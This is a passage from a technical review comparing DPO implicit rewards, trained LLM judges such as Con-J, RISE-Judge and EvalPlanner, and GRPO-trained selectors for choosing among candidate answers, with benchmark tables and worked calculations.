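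Ranking by log-ratio largely removes these effects, because they also influence the reference model's likelihoods. But small changes per token still add up over a long answer, so where DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected texts, the log-ratios of long candidates fall the most. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked how much each token contributes to the log-ratio during training. The 20% of tokens that contributed most at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. If two candidates differ mainly in wording, their order could therefore depend on when training stops.

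Hosseini and colleagues do not report how the log-ratio would perform as a ranking score. Length and wording probably cause little trouble in their setting, because a single generator writes all the candidates for a test problem. The reference term may help if solutions to which the first generator assigns high probability are more often right. But on majority-wrong questions, it would tend to favour the common mistake. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, falls back on plain likelihood when a DPO model's reference model is unavailable.

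### How often likelihoods agree with preferences

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, from 2024, measured how often models trained on human preferences give the preferred text in a pair a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most did so for less than 60% of pairs on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four widely used 7-billion-parameter models, two of them trained with DPO, scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing. Length probably accounts for much of this, since people tend to prefer longer answers and longer text tends to have a lower total likelihood. Dividing the log-likelihood by length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

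With perfect optimisation, the same measure without length correction would in theory have reached 93% to 99% for the median setting of β, far above what the models achieved. The study attributes the shortfall to the reference model's initial ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected text by c units of log-probability, DPO corrects the ranking only once the loss on that pair falls to −ln σ(βc) or lower. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.31 when c is 10, and to 0.007 when c is 50. The hardest pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, which is consistent with longer texts producing larger gaps in log-probability.

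In a training run with Pythia 2.8B on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss reached its minimum. The implicit reward margin kept growing on most pairs, so this does not show that the log-ratio had failed to fit the labels. Ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while quality fell. The V-STaR verifier also got better at selecting answers while getting worse at generating them.

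### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ranked answers by log-ratio, the implicit reward, and compared the results with reward models trained on the same pairs. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model was trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

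Two further experiments with Gemma 2B tested changes in the prompts and changes in the answers separately. In one, the scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but Llama 3 models wrote new answers and GPT-4 labelled them. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second experiment resembles choosing among another model's answers.

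Lin and colleagues also used each scorer to label new pairs for repeated rounds of DPO. A model that started with a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% after two rounds with the reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. They did not study code generation or reasoning tasks, where V-STaR had succeeded.

### Reliance on wording

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO-trained model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without being likely to write a correct one. Its implicit reward can separate all correct answers from incorrect ones by a margin δ even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that began with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could still have a chance below one in 40 million. Razin and colleagues use this result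 to argue against one proposed explanation for the gap, that DPO has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognise them.

They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 small graphs, the DPO model generated no valid routes, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the reward model's 98.0%.

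Their own explanation, the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens, rests on formulas for how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other text. For a reward model with fixed internal representations, the change is proportional to

⟨h, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h represents the new text, h_w the preferred text and h_l the rejected one, and the brackets denote a dot product. A paraphrase with h close to h_w therefore gains too.

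The corresponding formula for the implicit reward has a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from the new text and one from a training text. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical and can be negative if they differ, especially when either could plausibly replace the other. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of "agree" can lower that of "concur". In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on answers whose tokens never appeared in training.

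Implicit rewards did even worse in a small experiment. Both they and the reward models learned to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement, and both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models' accuracy was still 100%, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback for chat and RewardMATH for mathematics.

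| Training data | Test data | Reward model, % | Implicit reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for selecting mathematical solutions, because the implicit reward was almost perfect on held-out problems from its own dataset but barely better than guessing on another mathematics set. In the third row, by contrast, the implicit reward did better, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. The gap also remained when they trained implicit rewards without a reference model, which suggests that ranking by plain likelihood, as V-STaR does, would not avoid the problem.

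*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, shows a similar gap. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averages 55.4, while four dedicated reward models of about the same size score between 61.9 and 70.0. These models had different training data, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the type of score.

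### Asking whether the answer is correct

A language model can also score an answer by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, instead of by the answer's own likelihood. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such verifiers by ordinary next-token prediction. A stronger version writes out a check of the solution first, repeats this 32 times, and averages the probabilities of "Yes".

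Zhang and colleagues, two of whom helped create V-STaR, report that their verifiers beat DPO verifiers, classifiers and untrained judges on word-manipulation tasks and mathematics. In each comparison, all the verifiers chose from the same candidates. With solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the verifier that writes out its checks raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% without verification to 93.4%. This is the total gain from verification, not the gain over the DPO verifier.

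The verifiers differed in more than their training loss. For the mathematics tasks, the stronger verifier was trained on explanations that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a reference solution. Its 32 written checks also take far more computation than a likelihood score. By default, its training included correct solutions as well, so that one model could both solve problems and verify answers. Zhang and colleagues note that combining these abilities has been difficult with DPO verifiers, which is consistent with the decline in V-STaR's generation ability.

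This design addresses the weakness Razin and colleagues identified. The candidate is part of the prompt, so an unusual phrase does not lower the score merely by being improbable. In their experiments, scorers based on the probability of "Yes" performed about as well on paraphrases as ordinary reward models.

### Which results conflict

On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no difference between implicit and explicit rewards, but Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets Lin and colleagues used for training. Training settings may be part of the reason, since Lin and colleagues gave DPO two passes through the data and the reward model only one. However, Razin and colleagues report that their results held across several learning rates and values of β, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

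Their results on unfamiliar data are easier to reconcile, because the two studies tested different tasks. The reward model did better in the 2024 study on chat, summarisation and similar tasks, while the implicit reward did better in the later study when the data changed from chat to mathematics and code. *Generative Verifiers* does not contradict V-STaR either, because V-STaR beat a classifier and was not compared with a verifier that writes out its checks.

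Differences between the tasks may explain why plain likelihoods worked for V-STaR when the chat models' ranking accuracies were 40% to 42%. V-STaR trained on many pairs per problem, with labels from answer keys or tests, whereas the chat models had to rank texts of varying length and style according to human taste. Best-of-64 also requires only that the top-ranked candidate be correct, so a verifier can succeed even if it misorders many of the pairs below it.

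Results differ most sharply in mathematics. V-STaR's verifier, trained on GSM8K, still helped on MATH problems, whereas implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH fell to chance on another mathematics set. This is probably because V-STaR's candidate solutions to the MATH problems still came from a generator trained on GSM8K, so their style stayed the same. If so, a V-STaR verifier could fail on solutions by an unrelated model, which Hosseini and colleagues did not test. Developers who want to select among answers from several models should run that test before relying on DPO likelihoods.

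## Why train a judge on pairs of its own verdicts?

A judge reads the candidate answers in its prompt, so its choice depends less on their exact wording than a ranking by likelihood does. But training a judge with DPO requires pairs of written judgments, which usually give reasons and then a verdict. Ordinary preference data contain only answers and labels. Annotators rarely explain why answer A is better, and they have no reason to write a plausible but mistaken argument for answer B.

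The judge can supply both texts in each pair. If developers sample it several times on the same two answers, it often reaches different verdicts, and the existing label shows which are right. The rejected texts are then mistakes this judge makes, and developers don't need a stronger model to write the preferred ones.

### How Con-J makes its pairs

Con-J is the judge that Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained in this way. (The published version has the title *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*.) The name refers to contrastive judgment pairs, in which one judgment reaches the right verdict and the other does not. Starting from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they proceed as follows:

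1. Show the model a question and two answers, and sample eight judgments. Each has a field for the rationale and then a field for the number of the better answer.
2. Sort the judgments by the human label. Those with the right verdict are preferred, and those with the wrong verdict, or none, are rejected.
3. Match preferred with rejected judgments, which gives up to four pairs when the eight samples split evenly.
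4. Tell the model which answer is better and ask it to explain why. Then tell it the opposite and ask again. This gives one more pair.
5. Train the model on all the pairs by DPO, with the untrained model as the reference. A small supervised term also raises the log-probability of the preferred judgments directly.

The fourth step, hint-driven sampling, is necessary because all eight judgments sometimes agree, leaving nothing to contrast. In the seating example, a model that overlooks rotations might choose 120 over 24 all eight times. The model most needs correction on questions like this, but repeated sampling alone would leave them out of the training data. Ye and colleagues introduce hints to handle such cases, but their algorithm adds a hinted pair for every question.

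### The comparison with reward models

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and two reward models on the same human preferences, with about 120,000 pairs for text creation (such as poems and headlines) and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One reward model scored each answer alone, and the other took both answers as input.

| Accuracy, % | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
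| Judge trained without DPO | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Reward model, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model, both answers together | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Only the three-point gap on text creation was statistically significant. On mathematics and code, where answers can be right or wrong, Con-J did about as well as a reward model but used more computing power.

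Hints account for much of Con-J's result. Without them, it fell below both reward models on all three tasks and lost 11 points on text creation. This is probably because a reward model learns from every labelled pair of answers, whereas a judge without hints learns only from pairs on which its own sampled verdicts differ.

### Why imitation taught so little

The judge trained without DPO learned to imitate correct judgments through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and gained only 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8 points over the untrained model. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned the form of a judgment but not how to reach the right one. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is a correct judgment for one prompt, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for another. A model can make both sentences more probable by learning the wording they share, without learning to identify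 which answer has the errors.

DPO puts more weight than supervised fine-tuning on what distinguishes the two judgments. The words they share before they first diverge have no effect on DPO's gradient, because their contributions cancel. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the preferred text, including stock phrases that are just as common in wrong judgments. Most of the preferred text was already probable, because the model wrote it.

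In other experiments, too, imitation added little once a model could already judge. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) first taught two small models to judge from 707 examples, then trained them further on preferences from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of better and worse answers in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. When the further training imitated correct judgments, Llama-3-8B scored 74.8% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.8%, both slightly worse than after the first 707 examples. When it used DPO with a supervised term instead, they scored 83.2% and 83.3%.

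*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) is one apparent exception. It used imitation alone and raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench over five rounds. A model answered a user's instruction, then wrote an altered version of the instruction and a good answer to that version. The second answer is a poor response to the original instruction, so the first could be labelled as better without human preferences. For each pair of answers, the researchers sampled 15 judgments, kept one that was correct and discarded the rest.

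Two details make this result easier to reconcile with Con-J's. The judgments for the first round came from a different model, Mixtral, and that round alone raised the score to 83.9%. The total gain was also uneven, with 25 points on hard chat and 22 on safety but only 2.5 on reasoning, the category closest to choosing between solutions. Agreement with human judges on a separate chat benchmark rose by about one point. Each round also learns from the judgments of the last, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) warns that this process may amplify biases the model had at the start.

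### What the written reasons contributed

Preference data often contain misleading cues. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a model may learn to prefer length. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding cues to a share γ of their mathematics data, in which every preferred answer was correct and every rejected answer was wrong. For a format cue, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in everyday language and the wrong answers in formal language. For a verbosity cue, GPT-4o restated each correct answer without adding information, and the researchers appended the restatement to the original. They then tested the models on unmodified answers and on answers with the cue reversed, so that the wrong answer was the wordy one or the one in everyday language.

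After training on biased data, Con-J did better than the reward model. On reversed cues, a version of Con-J that wrote only verdicts did significantly worse than the full version, which also wrote reasons, once γ exceeded 0.2 for format or 0.33 for verbosity. On unmodified answers, the two versions did about equally well. Writing reasons therefore protected the judge against a misleading cue without making it more accurate in general. Ye and colleagues suggest that the worked solutions already contain the reasoning that a judge would otherwise have to write out.

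They offer two explanations for the protection. First, the model has to learn to produce the rationale as well as the verdict, and the rationale depends less directly on the biased labels. Second, a judge keeps the output format of its original training, whereas a reward model starts with a new, randomly initialised output layer that it has to train on the biased data. The comparison with the verdict-only version supports the first explanation. The second depends on the assumption that the original model's parameters are already close to ideal. The labels in this experiment were always correct, so it didn't test how well Con-J works when some are wrong.

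The judge's rationales were a poor guide to why it chose an answer. Ye and colleagues compared five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 judgment pairs, and had GPT-4o grade the rationales. With more training, the verdicts became more accurate and the rationales more correct, but the rationales agreed less often with the verdicts. One question asked how many metres of a 2,000-metre line soldiers had to build on each of the last two days, after building 350 metres on each of the first three. Con-J correctly chose 475 over 700, but its rationale called 700 "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the arithmetic error.

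This is unsurprising given how Con-J builds its pairs. Judgments are labelled only by their verdicts, so one with bad reasons counts as preferred if its verdict happens to be correct. Hints add to the problem, because the model has to give reasons for a verdict it did not reach by itself. When Ye and colleagues gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained model, it chose more accurately. The rationales therefore carry information, but perhaps only about which answer Con-J chose.

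### Where later judges get their rejected judgments

Later judges keep the contrast between right and wrong verdicts but obtain the wrong ones in different ways.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, train a judge called RISE-Judge in two stages. First, the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's judgments, but only on questions where GPT-4o picked the right answer in both orders of presentation. Then, for each question where GPT-4o failed to do so, they sample six judgments from the partly trained judge and pair right verdicts with wrong ones for DPO, which concentrates DPO on hard cases.

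| Training of the 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge | RewardBench, % |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model, no judge training | 87.0 |
| Imitation stage only | 87.7 |
| DPO stage only, on the instruction-tuned model | 91.8 |
| Both stages | 92.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the DPO stage. Each stage used about 20,000 examples, and doubling the number of DPO pairs made no obvious difference. Yu and colleagues also used the judge as a selector, running a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each prompt to find the best and worst. A chat model trained by DPO on these choices scored 7.60 out of 10 on a Chinese-language benchmark, up from 7.20 before this training. With GPT-4o's choices instead, it scored 7.40.

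Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, train a judge called EvalPlanner, which writes a plan for evaluating the answers and then carries it out. For each question they sample five plans and run each one eight times, four times in each order of the answers. The rejected judgments are runs that end in the wrong verdict. They drop a question if no run reaches the right verdict, so unlike Con-J, EvalPlanner cannot learn from questions that the judge always gets wrong. As they define the pairs, the preferred and rejected judgments share a plan. The plan's probability therefore cancels from the DPO loss, which directly trains only the execution and the verdict.

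In a small version of the experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, imitation raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 86.8%, and DPO raised it further to 90.5%. The full version used 22,000 pairs of answers. One round of DPO on the first 5,000 pairs gave 92.3%, and one round on all the pairs gave 92.5%. Using the remaining pairs in a second round instead, with new judgments sampled from the improved judge, gave 93.9%. Fresh samples from the current judge seem to have mattered more than the number of pairs.

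In *Think-J*, Huang and colleagues train a second model, a critic, to write reasons for a given verdict. When the judge is right, the critic writes a case for the wrong answer, which becomes the rejected judgment, and when the judge is wrong, it writes a case for the correct answer, which becomes the preferred one. Every question therefore yields a pair, as with Con-J's hints. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B than when both judgments came from sampling.

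*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger training set, with 680,000 examples. It includes three types of DPO pair, aimed at writing useful critiques, reaching accurate verdicts, and understanding what makes a response good or bad. The 2024 preprint reports the best performance on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

| Judge | Size of model | Source of rejected judgments | RewardBench, % |
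|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 7 billion | Its own wrong verdicts, plus hints | 87.1 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 70 billion | None: it discards wrong verdicts | 88.3 |
| Think-J, DPO version | 7 and 8 billion | Its own wrong verdicts, plus a critic's | 83.3 and 83.2 |
| RISE-Judge | 32 billion | Its own wrong verdicts on hard questions | 92.7 |
| EvalPlanner | 70 billion | Its own failed executions of a plan | 93.9 |

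The largest judge from *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, with 70 billion parameters, also scored 92.7%. These scores don't show which training method is best, because the judges started from different models and learned from different data. The comparisons within each experiment are better evidence about DPO.

High scores on RewardBench also overstate how well these judges select answers. Saha and colleagues tested EvalPlanner on JudgeBench, which pairs strong models' answers to hard questions, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge gave it with the answers in either order. The version built on Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.6%, up from 48.6% before training. The version built on Llama-3.1-70B, which had reached 93.9% on RewardBench, scored 50.9%, up from 50.3%. The smaller RISE-Judge, with 7 billion parameters, shows a similar drop. *S2J* (2025) lists it at 88.2% on RewardBench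 but at 59.1% and 59.8% on the correctness and human preference parts of another benchmark, PPE.

EvalPlanner made a clear gain on one test that resembles best-of-N selection. Saha and colleagues used pairs of answers from the same small model, only one of which met all the constraints in the prompt. Because the answers shared a style, the judge had little except their content to tell them apart. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders of presentation rose from 52.2% to 65.4%.

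DPO is no longer the usual choice for new judges. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists four judges whose training goes beyond imitation, and three of them use reinforcement learning on their verdicts. *JURIST* (2026), which trains a judge for code, treats DPO as one of four options, alongside reinforcement learning and two other preference losses.

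### When both judgments lose probability

DPO can lower the loss on a pair while making both texts less probable, as in the earlier example with log-ratios of −2 and −10. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred text's probability. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be better or worse than the two in the pair.

The problem is most likely when the two texts are nearly alike, as judgments often are. Suppose that answer A in the seating example ends in 24, and that the judge has written these two sentences:

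- Preferred: "Answer A counts the rotations correctly, so it is better."
- Rejected: "Answer B counts the rotations correctly, so it is better."

The first word has the same probability in both sentences, so it cancels out of the loss. At the second word, DPO correctly raises the probability of "A" and lowers that of "B". The problem is with the words after that, which are identical in both sentences. Suppose the model gives "correctly" a probability of 0.9 in the first sentence and 0.6 in the second. The DPO loss falls as this gap widens. If the network represents the two sentences in almost the same way, it can't easily raise the word's probability in one and lower it in the other. But an update that lowers both will widen the gap, because the less certain prediction, 0.6, falls further.

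A simplified calculation shows when this happens. Assume that a training step changes only the network's last layer, and ignore any effect of one position in the text on another. The change in the log-probability of a shared word in the preferred text is then proportional to

|e − p_w|² − ρ (e − p_w)·(e − p_l),

where e is a vector with a 1 for the word in question and 0 for all others, p_w and p_l are the model's predicted probabilities at that point in the preferred and rejected texts, and ρ measures how similar the network's representations of the two contexts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (almost the same). If there is only one alternative to "correctly", the expression equals 0.02 − 0.08ρ. With unrelated contexts, the preferred text gains 0.02. Above ρ = 0.25, it loses. At ρ = 1 it loses 0.06 and the rejected text loses 0.24, so the gap between them still grows by 0.18.

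If "A" and "B" were equally likely at first, the deciding word adds 1 to the preferred text and subtracts 1 from the rejected one. Twenty shared words like "correctly" would outweigh that gain, leaving the preferred text at −0.2 and the rejected text at −5.8.

This does less harm to a judge than to a model that writes answers. In the example, the judge still becomes more likely to name A, which is all that a selector needs. But the rest of its text may get worse, with odd reasons or a format from which software can't read a verdict. The harm also depends on where the two texts differ. Two bare verdicts that differ only in their last token are almost identical, but they have no shared words after that token that could lose probability. The risk is probably greatest for judgments that diverge early and then follow the same outline, such as two executions of one EvalPlanner plan.

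### Keeping the preferred judgment probable

The usual remedy, used in Con-J, RISE-Judge and Think-J, is to add a supervised term, −α ln π(y_w), to the loss. This term rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred judgment, whatever happens to the rejected one. Yu and colleagues say it is meant to prevent over-optimisation. The weight α ranges from 0.000001 in Con-J to 0.2 in RISE-Judge and 1 in Think-J.

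In this example, with β = 0.1 and a pair the model does not yet rank either way, the DPO part of the gradient has a weight of 0.05. By the same calculation, a purely supervised step of unit size would add 0.9 to the log-probability of the preferred text and 1.1 to that of the rejected text, because the two share most of their words.

| Supervised weight α | Preferred text | Rejected text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
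| 0.000001 | −0.01 | −0.29 | +0.28 |
| 0.2 | +0.17 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| 1 | +0.89 | +0.81 | +0.08 |

Con-J's weight is too small to have an effect here. A weight of 0.2 keeps the preferred text's probability from falling and narrows the gap only slightly. A weight of 1 raises both texts' probabilities almost equally, so most of the update is imitation. The figures will differ for real networks, but the trade-off follows from the overlap between the texts.

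When Huang and colleagues removed the supervised term, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.2% to 81.2% with Llama-3-8B and from 83.3% to 82.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. Llama lost 9.5 points on hard chat and nothing elsewhere, while Qwen lost about six points on reasoning and gained 2.5 on safety. This is modest evidence that the term helps a judge, but accuracy alone can't show whether it helps by preventing likelihood displacement. EvalPlanner reached its high score with plain DPO, though Saha and colleagues made three choices that limit how far probabilities can drift. They started from a model that had already been trained to imitate correct judgments, used a very low learning rate and chose the stopping point on held-out data.

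DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), targets the fault more directly. It subtracts a penalty from the difference between the log-ratios:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − λ max( 0, ln( π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x) ) ) ] ).

The penalty is zero when the preferred text is at least as probable as under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of −2 for the preferred text and −10 for the rejected text, the DPO loss is 0.37, but the DPO-Positive loss with λ = 5 is 0.80, so training pushes the preferred text's probability back up. Unlike the supervised term, the penalty stops encouraging imitation once that probability returns to its reference level.

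Pal and colleagues found that DPO reduced the probability of preferred texts, especially when the paired texts differed by only a few edits, and that DPO-Positive gave better results. They tested models that write answers. Ye and colleagues cite this work but use the plain supervised term. Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also use that term, so the three groups' results don't show which remedy is better for a judge.

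## When is a reward model or reinforcement learning the better choice?

Con-J did at least as well as reward models trained on the same preferences, but it learned from judgments collected before training began. Reinforcement learning lets a judge write new judgments throughout training and rewards it when it picks the better answer. A developer can therefore use the same labelled answers to train a reward model that scores candidates, or to train a judge with either DPO or reinforcement learning.

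### Rewarding correct verdicts

RLHF needs a reward model because a new chat reply has no existing score to look up. A judge's verdict is easier to grade if the training data record which answer is better, since a few lines of code can compare the verdict with that label and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This verdict-correctness reward involves no learned reward model, so the judge can't exploit flaws in one, but it can still learn errors in the labels.

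Even for chat, developers can build pairs in which the better answer is known. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the 22,000 pairs from EvalPlanner. For the 17,000 chat prompts, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the instruction, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For the 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer does not reach the reference answer.

Several of these judges learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

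1. Sample a group of judgments on the same candidates from the current judge.
2. Give each judgment its reward, r.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's advantage.
4. Make judgments with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.
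5. Sample new judgments from the updated judge and repeat.

Suppose a judge compares 24 with 120 eight times in the seating example and picks the correct answer, 24, three times. If a right judgment earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right judgment has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65. PPO instead uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward.

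When all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that question. Con-J's hints solve this problem for DPO, but GRPO has no direct counterpart, because it learns from judgments that the judge writes unaided. Developers instead choose questions of suitable difficulty. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept only pairs that the starting judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

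The one-token analysis of DPO extends to this reward. The following is again an original calculation. If a share q of the labels favour A, the verdict A earns q on average and B earns 1 − q. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal log-odds of A are

ℓ = ℓ_ref + (2q − 1)/β.

For q = 0.7, β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, this gives a probability of 0.98. In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes the shift about two to three times as large, which raises the probability above 0.999. When 30% of the labels disagree, GRPO can therefore make a judge nearly as certain as DPO does. Unlike DPO, GRPO has a finite optimum when the labels are unanimous, as long as β is above zero.

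### A small model trained to select

In February 2026, Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model to select a solution from a list of candidates, rewarding it when its verdict was correct. They took 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time and assembled lists of 2 to 16 of its solutions. Each list contained at least one correct solution, and at most half of its solutions were correct. The selector, itself a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, made 16 attempts at each list during training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

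The trained selector's gains over the vote described earlier, small on AIME and larger on HMMT, were on its own model's candidates. The selector also helped with candidates from larger models, although its training had included none. These are the results on HMMT 2025 with eight candidates per problem:

| Accuracy, % | Candidates from Qwen3-4B | Candidates from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 41.7 | 40.4 |
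| 1.7B selector, prompt only | 42.9 | 46.3 |
| Majority vote | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 8B selector, prompt only | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| 1.7B selector after training | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Ceiling (pass@8) | 60.0 | 56.7 |

With the 8B model's candidates, the trained selector found a correct solution almost every time there was one. However, the set has only 30 problems, so the selector's lead over the vote amounts to about two problems. On the two AIME sets, its lead with these stronger candidates was 0.7 to 2.0 points, again within the spread of repeated runs.

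Training the selector on code worked less well. On programming tasks, a single sample from the 1.7B model was right 33.5% of the time. The code-trained selector raised this to 36.8%, against a ceiling of 45.6%, and the mathematics-trained selector did almost as well, at 36.5%. On mathematics, the code-trained selector did worse than the vote in eight of nine comparisons. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to noisy unit-test labels. A reward for correct verdicts therefore depends heavily on how reliable the labels are.

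### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

The NVIDIA study included neither a reward model nor a DPO-trained judge. Two other studies compare DPO with reinforcement learning using the same training pairs and starting models.

Huang and colleagues trained reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, judges with DPO plus a supervised term, and judges with GRPO, all on HelpSteer2. The scores below are accuracies on RewardBench.

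| Accuracy, % | Llama-3-8B, overall | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, overall | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 83.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 61.4 |
| DPO-trained judge | 83.2 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| GRPO-trained judge | 84.1 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 80.4 |

GRPO beat DPO by 0.9 and 2.0 points overall, with almost no difference on reasoning. The reward model's results depended much more on the starting model. On reasoning, the reward model scored 14 points higher than the GRPO judge with Llama but 19 points lower with Qwen.

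The ranking of DPO and GRPO also depended on the setup. Both judges first imitated explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The main experiment used only the short explanation at the end of each response. When Huang and colleagues kept the long reasoning before it, the Llama judge scored 81.4% with DPO and 78.7% with GRPO. With PPO instead of GRPO, the Llama judge's score fell to 73.2%. Removing the reward for correct formatting lowered its GRPO score from 84.1% to 80.3%.

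Small differences in these tables deserve caution because some of the entries may be copying errors. The results for GRPO and Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, are identical in every category for Llama, and the PPO results for Qwen are identical to those of the judge trained by imitation.

Whitehouse and colleagues provide stronger evidence for reinforcement learning. They applied GRPO to the pairs used to train EvalPlanner in two rounds of DPO. PPE Correctness is the part of PPE that compares answers to questions with checkable solutions, so it is the closest of these tests to best-of-N selection. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can assess content regardless of style.

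| Judge | PPE Correctness, % | JudgeBench, % | RewardBench, % | RM-Bench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 54.7 | 32.3 | 69.5 | 54.0 |
| 8B, DPO | 53.0 | 30.2 | 83.0 | 68.1 |
| 8B, GRPO | 59.2 | 42.0 | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| 70B, untrained | 65.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| 70B, DPO | 70.2 | 56.6 | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| 70B, GRPO | 72.9 | 60.0 | 93.3 | 82.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, DPO raised the RewardBench score by over 13 points but left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. GRPO improved all four benchmark scores. At 70 billion parameters, the difference between the two methods was smaller, and DPO was half a point ahead on RewardBench. GRPO's lead on JudgeBench at that size is about 12 pairs out of 350. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is more convincing because that test has 12,700 pairs.

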